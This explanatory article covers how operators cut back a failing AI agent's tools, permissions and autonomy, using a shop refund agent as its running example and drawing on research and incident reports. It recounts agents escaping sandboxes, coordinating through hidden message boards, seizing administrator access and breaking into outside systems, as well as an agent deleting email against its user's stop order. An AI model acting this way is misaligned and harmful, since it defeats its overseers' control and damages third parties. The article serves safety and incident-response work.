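# Reducing an AI system's scope or autonomy to regain control during a failure

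## What does it mean to reduce an AI system's autonomy during a failure?

Scope reduction is the deliberate removal of some of a running AI system's tools, permissions, reach or autonomy while the rest of the system keeps working. Operators use it to limit the harm from a misbehaving system without losing everything the system does for them. They might withdraw its permission to make payments, cut its connection to the internet, or have a person approve each action before it runs. Engineers have long built aircraft and industrial plants that fall back to simpler modes when a part fails. In AI, scope reduction has become a pressing issue with agents, which act on other systems as well as producing text. Companies began to deploy agents in large numbers in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from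 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that includes interruptibility among its ten principles. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse what it has done, and the agent should be unable to tamper with those controls.

### The agent and its parts

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It reads something, takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the agent more broadly, as the model and all the software around it. The broader definition is useful here because nearly everything an operator can take away quickly is in that software.

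A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. A permission is a right to take a certain kind of action, enforced by software outside the model. An instruction not to issue refunds is weaker than withholding the permission to issue them, because the instruction works only if the model follows it. The agent's tools and permissions together determine its action space, the set of actions it can take at a given moment. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task.

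Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 600 refund requests an hour, averaging $40 each. The agent can read orders, draft replies, send email and issue refunds. It also runs three subagents: one looks up delivery records, one examines customers' photographs of damaged goods, and one searches past claims for signs of fraud. One day the agent starts approving refunds it should refuse, and nobody knows why yet. The shop would lose at most about $400 a minute, even if every approval were wrong, so its operators have a little time to think.

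### Shutdown, rollback and limits set in advance

Switching the agent off would stop the bad refunds, but it would also stop the order look-ups, drafted replies and correct refunds while requests kept arriving at the same rate. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an alternative from IBM, a "containment ladder" that replaces the binary choice between allowing an agent to run and killing it. Its steps range from slowing the agent's tool calls, through isolating sensitive resources, to a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

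Rollback means returning software, a model or data to an earlier version. It deals with what has already happened, whereas a reduction limits what can happen next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes enforcement that constrains an action beforehand from measures that address its effects afterwards. Those measures include compensation, an offsetting action such as charging a customer's card to recover a wrong refund, which can itself fail. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the last few turns from an agent's record undoes neither a file it wrote nor a request it sent. Likewise, if the shop restores last week's version of the model, the model may judge new claims as it did then, but the shop doesn't recover refunds it has already paid. A careless restore can even cancel a reduction by bringing back authority the agent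 should no longer have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority resurrection" and lists it among the known attacks on agents that resume from a saved state.

Limits set before deployment follow the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task needs. People set these limits with time to think and for conditions they expect, whereas a reduction responds to a fault that has already appeared, with work in progress. The distinction is less clear when software adjusts permissions from task to task. A system called Progent, for example, can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them. Reductions also depend on the earlier design. The shop can withdraw refunds alone only if its developers gave refunds a separate permission. If a single login covers both reading orders and paying out money, the operators must take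 away both or neither.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers use numbered scales to describe how much a machine does without a person. The best-known early scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on controlling undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely. Later authors usually reprint its ten levels in roughly the following form. The right-hand column applies them to refunds.

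| Level | What the computer does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A member of staff reads the claim and decides alone |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Lists refund, replacement, store credit and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers refund or replacement |
| 4 | Recommends one | Recommends a $40 refund |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays once someone clicks "accept" |
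| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Pays after ten minutes if nobody objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and notifies staff |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Pays; staff can look the decision up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Pays and reports only the claims it selects |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Pays, with no report and no way to object |

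The step from level 6 down to level 5 looks small but is probably the most important in an emergency. If nobody is watching, a payment that would go through at level 6 is held at level 5 until someone approves it.

A single number leaves out a lot of detail, because one system does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The shop's agent gathers orders and delivery records (acquisition), compares them with the claim and the photographs (analysis), decides on a refund or a refusal (selection) and sends the payment (implementation). If it normally does all of this at level 7, the operators can lower selection to level 4, so that the agent only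 recommends and a person decides, and leave acquisition and analysis unchanged. Staff then receive each claim with the paperwork already assembled.

Whether having a person at the point of decision helps depends on where the fault lies. If the agent reads the evidence correctly but applies the wrong rule, the person will catch the error. If the photograph subagent sees damage that is not there, the person receives a tidy summary of a false finding and may well approve it. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. Removing automation changes their work too, because someone has to make the decisions the agent no longer makes.

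Feng and colleagues built their scale for AI agents around the role left to the user. In ascending order of autonomy, the roles are these:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest actions but carries out none without approval.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
- A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and acts. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
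- An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

An agent that must ask before every action belongs near the operator end of this scale, although the name "approver" seems to fit. Observer-level systems are a concern for anyone planning reductions, because they give users no option between full operation and shutdown. A "user" in this scheme can also be another AI agent. The refund agent is the user of the shop's three subagents, so requiring them to get their user's approval would send their requests to the system that is failing.

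Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which shrinks when an agent has fewer tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has much agency and little autonomy. During a failure, operators can therefore reduce agency by taking away the refund tool, or reduce autonomy by keeping the tool but requiring consent for its use.

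*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) makes finer distinctions. It rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, with separate ratings for autonomy, action authority, system reach and reversibility. Removing the refund tool would lower the shop agent's action authority from 3, full authority over transactions, to 2, the right to create and change content. But a 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the highest risk tier, so lowering one rating may not lower the overall rating.

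Reducing an agent's autonomy does not repair the agent. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, and note that the organisation can expand or restrict the agent's permissions without reassessing its abilities. Similarly, in approval mode, where a person must accept each action the agent proposes, the refund agent will still propose bad refunds as often as before, but fewer of them will be paid.

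### Stopping safely, or carrying on with less

Safety engineers classify systems by what happens after a failure. A fail-safe system moves into a safe state, where people can leave it without the harm growing, and stays there. The usual example is a railway whose signals all turn red, which stops the trains and delays the passengers. A fail-operational system keeps working because stopping would be dangerous, as it would for an aircraft in flight.

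Writers disagree about what "fail-operational" means. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) reviews how the term and related ones are used in writing about cars. Some writers reserve "fail-operational" for a system that loses nothing, while others accept a core function that lasts until the vehicle reaches a defined state. Several prefer "fail-degraded" for continued operation at reduced performance. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, also discussed in the paper, requires only that a fail-operational system keep providing a minimal level of service. His looser definition best fits an AI agent whose scope or autonomy has been reduced.

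The computer security term *fail soft*, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closer still. It means the "selective termination of affected, non-essential system functions" when a failure occurs. NIST's *fail safe*, by contrast, means ending functions in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life. In the shop's case, the affected function is essential, because issuing refunds is the reason the agent exists. Ending it protects the money but moves the work to a fallback, meaning a simpler system or a human procedure that takes over.

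A fail-safe design for an agent is also difficult because it requires knowing what the safe state would be. According to Stolte and colleagues' summary of Kopetz, a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. In a train control system, the controlled object is the train. For the refund agent, it is the shop's money, its order records and its promises to customers, and halting a program does not put those in order. If the operators stop the agent after it has emailed a customer that $40 is on the way but before it pays, the customer is expecting money that nobody is sending. If they stop it after the payment but before it marks the order as refunded, the next person to open the file may pay again.

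*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives two general reasons why this happens with agents more than with chatbots. Many of an agent's actions are hard or impossible to reverse, and each step builds on the ones before, so an unchecked assumption at step two affects everything after it. Restarting the interrupted task doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, repeating an action is safe only if there is evidence that it never ran, a second run changes nothing, or something filters out duplicates. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, also found that pausing or cancelling an agent in widely used software frameworks does not always stop actions already under way.

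An agent usually has to do some work to reach a safe state. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists what an agent should do when interrupted: make no further changes, hold or cancel queued operations, save its current state, report that it has paused, and wait for explicit clearance before resuming. Developers can also arrange tasks so that there are fewer moments when an interruption would cause problems. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that holds back an agent's irreversible actions until it can check the task as a whole. The refund agent's email and payment would then both wait for that check, and an interruption before it would leave the customer with neither. This would presumably delay every honest claim somewhat.

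### The shop's options

Back at the shop, the agent is still approving refunds it should refuse. Its operators can do any of the following, in rough order from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Leave the agent running and have staff check a sample of its decisions.
2. Cap the number of refunds it can issue in an hour.
3. Let it issue small refunds alone and send larger ones to a person.
4. Put every refund in approval mode.
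5. Take away the refund tool and have staff make the payments, while the agent goes on reading orders and writing to customers.
6. Take away email too and stop the three subagents, so that the agent only reads orders and drafts replies for staff to send.
7. Pause the agent, save its state and hand the whole queue to people.
8. Shut the agent down and cancel its credentials.

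## What can be taken away from a running AI system?

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on an AI model already in use. They were writing for the companies that build the most advanced models, and they found very little public work on the subject. The five kinds are these:

- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
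- Frequency limits cap the prompts a model accepts, the calls it makes to other software, or the number of its users and applications.
- Capability restrictions filter dangerous outputs, reset sessions, or shrink the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This group includes "autonomy limits", which stop a model from setting itself new sub-goals, or let it answer questions but not carry out tasks.
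- Use-case restrictions bar a model from high-stakes work or replace it with a narrower version. O'Brien and colleagues put "tool use limits" here, meaning limits on web browsing, function calls and the use of other software.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power and destroying it.

A developer can combine these restrictions. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it some months later. Shutting the model down would have cut those customers off too. A developer can't enforce most of these restrictions once outsiders have their own copy of the model.

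The list suits a company that serves a model to many customers. A business running one agent has less control over the model but more over what the agent can access, which is the focus of newer work. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to build a separate switch for each tool. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, treats an agent much like an employee's account and lets the security system withdraw some or all of its access when it detects a risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the response to the incident's severity, and for the most severe class it proposes cutting off networks, denying the system computing power and coordinating internationally.

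### What each restriction stops

Approval mode leaves every tool in place, and the software around the model enforces it. It can take effect from the agent's next action, while reading, analysis and drafting continue as before. It can't stop a bad refund that the reviewer accepts. At 600 requests an hour, the shop's staff would also have to review one request every six seconds.

The software may also fail to hold an action back for review. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which offer approval before an action runs. In all five, when a model requests several actions in one step, pausing one for approval does not pause the others. A refund can go out while the operator is still reading, and clicking "reject" then does not stop it. In tests with four live models on three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the flaw, a consequential action ran during the pause in 215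 of 1,200 runs. This never happened when every action had to pass through a separate gate outside the framework. The flaw is probably rarer in ordinary work, since the models mostly made changes one at a time on an independent customer-service benchmark. But GPT-4o requested both actions together in all 500 runs of tasks that called for two, such as deploying software and notifying a team.

Read-only tools let the agent look things up but not change them. The gateway, the software through which all the agent's tool calls pass, is the natural place to enforce this. According to AWS, a switch there needs no redeployment, and agents that regularly check a central settings service can respond within seconds. AWS also recommends a tested fallback for every tool, such as keyword search in place of a more sophisticated search, because an agent that unexpectedly loses a tool may fail altogether.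 With read-only tools, the refund agent could still compare a claim with the delivery record, but it could also reach the wrong conclusion and pass it to staff, or copy one customer's details into a reply to another.

A spending cap limits the loss without anyone having to find the fault. If the payment system rejects any refund that would take the agent's total for the hour above $2,400, the maximum loss falls from $24,000 an hour to $2,400, and everything except payment carries on. But an agent approving every claim would reach the cap in six minutes, and honest customers would have to wait until the next hour. A cap on the number of refunds is weaker, since the agent could still make a few very large ones.

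Revoking credentials takes away the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service that the agent may act. It doesn't need the agent's cooperation, and it works almost at once if the service checks the credential on every request. The agent keeps whatever doesn't depend on that credential. According to Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), other credentials derived from the revoked one, permissions that a service has cached, and work that a service has already accepted can all survive. Operators can also forget to revoke access. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that keep a temporary permission after the reason for it has gone. It proposes removing the permission from the options the agent sees and rejecting any later attempt to use it.

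Blocking network access, usually with a firewall, stops an agent from sending data out or attacking outside systems. New connections fail immediately, but the agent can still work on local files and damage them. A total block would nearly shut down the refund agent, which needs the network to reach orders and payments, so the shop would leave a few addresses open. Agents can use open addresses in unexpected ways. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository as a message board.

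Clearing an agent's memory removes a false belief or a planted instruction. Operators can do it in seconds by starting a new session, and the agent keeps its tools and permissions. The error returns if it came from the model or from a document the agent will read again. Clearing the memory also erases records of unfinished work, such as which customers the agent has promised money, so operators should save a copy of the memory first.

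Leaving the memory alone can let errors persist. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted schedule into its shared memory before the alarm was raised. The researchers tried eleven strategies, five times each, and the assistant never gave a correct answer afterwards, even where they had blocked its commands to the lamps. Instead of wiping everything, *PropGuard* (2026) proposes finding the agent where the contamination entered, cleaning the affected memory or input, and rerunning the later work from a corrected response.

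Switching to a smaller or older model is fast if the operators keep one ready. The replacement has the same tools and permissions, so it can do the same kinds of damage. Switching helps most when a model update introduced the fault, and hardly at all when the fault is in the data. A weaker model also isn't necessarily more obedient. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in AuthorizationBench, a test of whether agents stay within what their users have allowed, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software, task completion did not correlate with overstepping.

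### Instructions in the prompt

An operator can tell the agent to stop issuing refunds, which takes seconds and needs no preparation but works only if the model complies. A check at the payment system runs after the model has chosen its action, and its result doesn't depend on what the model has read. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), therefore advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted source of code and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

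The software in *AIR* (2026) checks for an incident after each step the agent takes, then contains the harm using the agent's own tools. This lets the software repair damage as well as stop it, but it depends on tools that the operators may want to take away.

Instructions can also disappear. On a long task an agent accumulates more text than its model can take in, so its software replaces older text with a summary, a process that developers call compaction. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, studied what happens when the summary omits the operator's limits. They put five models through 1,800 simulated runs in 16 kinds of work, from calendars to cloud computing. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish it without breaking a rule. The main experiment varied the urgency of the task, whether the limits survived in the summary, and whether the software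 made a forbidden action possible. A run counted as a loss of control only if the agent did something unauthorised that had an actual effect in the simulation. The rates below come from 300 runs each:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still visible to the agent | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take an action that the software doesn't offer. They are also the best argument for withdrawing a tool, because the agent then stays within its limits even if it has forgotten them. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate of the forbidden action from 49.3% to 60.7% when the limits were missing and the action was possible.

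In ten further kinds of work, agents faced urgency, had a forbidden action available and were missing the limits that ruled it out. They took the forbidden action in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% for one model to 92% for another. In the customer-refund task, where the forbidden action was to transfer the money, the rate was 48%. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero in all ten. In four of these kinds of work, summarising led to no violations when the summaries kept the limits, but the violation rate was 87% when they left the limits out.

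Ying and colleagues suggest that limits are easy to lose because a summary of progress records what the agent has done and what remains, rather than what it must not do. In one task, the summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the version to restore, but omitted the need to wait for the release owner's approval, and the agent went ahead without it. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so their figures show how much losing them matters, not how often ordinary software loses them.

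This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Her instruction had worked on a small test inbox. In a post reproduced on Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026), Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

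The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete some. The cause is also somewhat uncertain. According to SmarterArticles, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This fits poorly with the explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, though her question may have reminded it, and an agent's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. Either way, nothing between the agent and the mailbox seems to have enforced her instruction. Yue could probably have stopped the agent from a phone by revoking its access at the email service, because this would not have required the agent to read or obey anything.

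### Stopping subagents

When an agent starts a subagent, it usually passes on some of its permissions. In Zhan and colleagues' system the rule is

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

The subagent can get only permissions that the administrator allows it and that its parent also holds. If the refund agent can't close customer accounts, its fraud subagent can't either, even if the administrator would have allowed the subagent to. But a limit applied only when a subagent starts won't restrict one that is already running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority again at every privileged action, so that removing a permission from the parent also removes it from its existing subagents.

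Stopping the parent may leave its subagents running with nobody in charge. *Risks and Controls* describes this failure and says that the interruption should pass down to the subagents. Queued work can still run after the parent and its subagents have stopped. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and detects that its process has exited. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and another worker can still act on it. For the shop, that message might be a refund request waiting at the payment company.

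Zhu and Wang's procedure for closing down such a tree of agents starts at the top and deals with the individual tasks late:

1. Stop issuing new authority, so that no agent in the tree can start another or obtain a new credential.
2. Put a block at every service where actions take effect. The payment company now rejects refunds that rely on the old authority.
3. Close the remaining tasks, queues, timers and credentials, and account for any messages still in transit.
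4. Declare the tree stopped only when every service has confirmed it. If one does not answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operators have waited.

If the shop stopped the refund agent's subagents first, the agent might start new ones. Zhu and Wang's small simulated test supports the second step. A scheduled action still went through late in the two runs that used only cancellation and in the one that only stopped new grants of authority. In the runs that also had a block at the service, the service rejected the action.

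Automatic revocation can simplify this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when a credential becomes invalid, all credentials derived from it do too, including those of subagents. This can stop too much if someone else relies on one of the subagents. For instance, the shop's warehouse might also use the subagent that looks up delivery records. *VERA* (2026) offers a more exact rule: remove the failed link, work out which agents still have a valid chain of authorisation from someone, and stop only the agents that have lost theirs.

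Even a cleanly stopped agent may already have spread its error. Zhan and colleagues planted faults in teams of agents and compared ways of containing them. With the controls in Google's A2A software, cancelling just the faulty agent prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling every agent worked in all 42 runs but saved none of the healthy work at risk. Their own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read and traces where the bad data spread. It also prevented further harm in all 42 runs, and it preserved a median of 83% of the healthy work when it paused every affected agent and 100% when it cut only selected permissions and connections.

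The narrower cut keeps more of the system working but can leave some errors in place. In a test with real lamps and a corrupted calendar, it let an assistant keep answering five of six questions correctly, whereas pausing the affected agents stopped the assistant from answering at all. In the smart-home service with the corrupted schedule, the assistant stopped sending bad commands but still gave about 33 answers per run that relied on the bad data. Airlock also had the faulty output identified for it in the main comparisons, and operators often won't know which output is faulty. With 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites, records reached the controller 52 to 91 seconds late, and Airlock prevented all further harm in only one of the 22 runs at the larger scales.

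Removing subagents may sometimes make the remaining work safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model and doing the same tasks. One task was to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to trade one against the other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

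The researchers attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent had its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would miss patients, or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after controlling for whether any agent had done those three things. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification reliably helped, while having agents review one another's work did not.

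The explanation fit a second task, recommending news articles, less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models there, at 3 points. All the models were Anthropic's, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams and individuals from the start of a task instead of removing agents halfway through. Their results still suggest asking what a subagent does before stopping it, because stopping the only one that checks the others' work also ends those checks.

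### Four cuts to the refund agent

Suppose the shop's operators apply four restrictions, each on top of the ones before.

| Restriction | What the agent still does | What stops or passes to staff | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap its refunds at $2,400 an hour | Everything, until the allowance runs out | Refunds above the cap | Up to $2,400 an hour in wrong refunds |
| Put refunds in approval mode | Reads orders, runs its subagents, emails customers, proposes refunds | The decision to pay | Wrong refunds that staff accept, up to the cap |
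| Revoke its permission to issue refunds | Reads, analyses, recommends and emails | Making the payments | Emails promising money that staff then refuse; payments by staff on bad advice |
| Revoke email and stop the three subagents | Reads orders and drafts replies | Sending replies; checking deliveries, photographs and past claims | Misleading drafts; fraud that staff miss |

The third cut also removes a protection, because the cap applies only to refunds that the agent issues. Once staff pay refunds from their own accounts, nothing limits the total unless the shop caps those accounts too. The operators should find out whether the fraud subagent is part of the fault before they make the fourth cut. If it works from past claims and has not received any of the refund agent's conclusions, they could keep it running and send its findings straight to staff.

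## What have AI companies taken away in real incidents?

The most detailed public record of a company cutting back its own AI agents comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet from an environment designed to keep them offline, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI twice reduced what its agents could do. On July 5 and 6, it removed a shared credential and closed some known weak points, but agents were back on the internet two days later. The second reduction began on July 19 and expanded over ten days, until OpenAI had stopped running the model behind most of the attack.

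### OpenAI's first reduction

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it describe a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts around its public products, to measure the models' full ability. Instead, it relied on limits set in advance, running each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. But the agents could install software from an internal package server that could reach the internet. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, with more safeguards.

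OpenAI had warnings before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the server on June 26, and they kept using it until the volume of their activity took it offline late on July 4.

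The outage led to the first reduction. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5, took the server offline, saved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 on July 6 it brought a rebuilt server online. OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the credential that all the agents had shared. The rebuilt server blocked the paths the agents had exploited and accepted fewer kinds of request. Around midday it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, which may have looked like proof that the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent reached an outside website, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

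The repair closed the route agents had used to become administrators. Agents tried to regain that control on July 9 and failed, but succeeded on July 13 through a different flaw. Rebuilding the server also wiped the old message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect.

It failed mainly because it addressed only the flaws responders knew about. The server was still connected to the outside and the agents could still send it requests, so any undiscovered flaw was as useful to them as the old ones had been. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it discovered that its agent was paying customers through a staff member's login, revoked that login and put the agent back to work without checking whether the payment system would accept requests by another route.

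The rebuild also didn't change the research model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that unauthorised data sharing between agents had risen sharply over one of the runs. Wiping the board deleted the messages but didn't undo what the model had learned about leaving them. The test hadn't changed either, and it still contained the unsolvable tasks that OpenAI later identified as a major cause of the behaviour.

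According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response also did not know about the message board, which one team had seen in May and the June 27 responders had seen again, and did not understand why communication between agents mattered. Someone who knew only about the outage and the administrator accounts would have seen a compromised server, and the standard remedy for that is to rebuild it. Knowing that the agents were also cooperating and getting online would have given them reason to keep the tests off.

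Stopping the test on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, might not have prevented the break-in, because a later test with the same model and server would have given the agents the same opportunities. OpenAI needed a pause long enough to find out what the agents had been doing, but the pause in early July lasted about two days.

### The attack and the second reduction

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data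 and code.

None of OpenAI's reductions shortened that attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped considerably by July 12 because many agents' runs had ended and the agents had found little that helped them with their test. The runs that had ended included those of every central coordinator the researchers identified. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

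The alert that led to the second reduction came at 12:03 on July 19, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were now attacking. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime agents had read 956 passwords and other stored secrets, taken control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has since set responders a limit of 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm before they pause an activity. The reductions then followed in this order:

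| Date | What OpenAI took away | What this achieved |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | The ExploitGym runs in progress | Stopped the agents at work, but left the accounts and processes they had created |
| July 20, first hours | Six workloads that agents had started, 311 repositories they used for messages and 22 administrator accounts | Removed the agents' means of communication and much of their lasting access |
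| July 20 | The ability to launch ExploitGym at all | Kept staff or software from restarting the test |
| July 20 onwards | At first, all outbound network access from research sandboxes; then the package server itself | Closed the routes through the server, including any that nobody had found |
| By July 23 | All known workloads on the research model's family, and access to the model files | Kept the models out of other experiments |
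| July 25 | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | Ended its use for any purpose, not only for cyber tests |
| July 29 | One more saved copy from the same family, which had been getting little use | Closed a gap in the July 23 shutdown |

Stopping the agents did not remove the access they had created. The administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on July 19 lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the test. OpenAI began by stopping the tasks, whereas Zhu and Wang's procedure would have blocked the services first. Shutting down only the research model would not have been enough either. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

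The network cut differed most from the first reduction. On July 6 OpenAI had kept the package server and tried to make it safe. This time it blocked the sandboxes' access to the server and then removed the server from that environment, so OpenAI no longer needed to know about every flaw in it. This was more reliable, but research unrelated to the incident also lost its network access. OpenAI's products ran separately and stayed on, so customers noticed nothing.

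OpenAI records no further break-ins after July 20. It is hard to tell which of the cuts prevented more, because OpenAI made most of them within hours of one another and had already stopped the test.

Shutting down the model took longest. OpenAI says the workloads "were reported shut down" on July 23, but the copy found six days later was still getting some traffic. OpenAI also does not explain why there was still training and use of the model to stop on July 25 if all the workloads had ended by July 23. Perhaps the first step covered running jobs and the second prohibited new ones. A research model exists in many saved copies, called checkpoints, and different teams may be using them or training other models from them. To withdraw a model completely, an operator needs a list of all these copies, and it seems that OpenAI had to compile its list during the emergency.

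Some of the emergency measures became permanent. By late August, OpenAI had barred its riskiest research workloads from the internet and limited them to a service that stores copies of web pages. It had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Some work was resuming, one workload at a time, but the largest planned training run remained on hold. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company moved the training of all its top models to a cached web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI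 had learned of such gaps in July through an outage and a security alert, rather than by looking for them.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, as soon as it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The agents did not have to escape from anything to do this, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests had left the internet connection open, even though the instructions told Claude that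 it had none.

Anthropic found these incidents by reading records of finished runs, so although it stopped its evaluations quickly, it was too late to limit the harm. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The most effective reduction in that incident came from PyPI, which knew nothing about the test. Its security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it.

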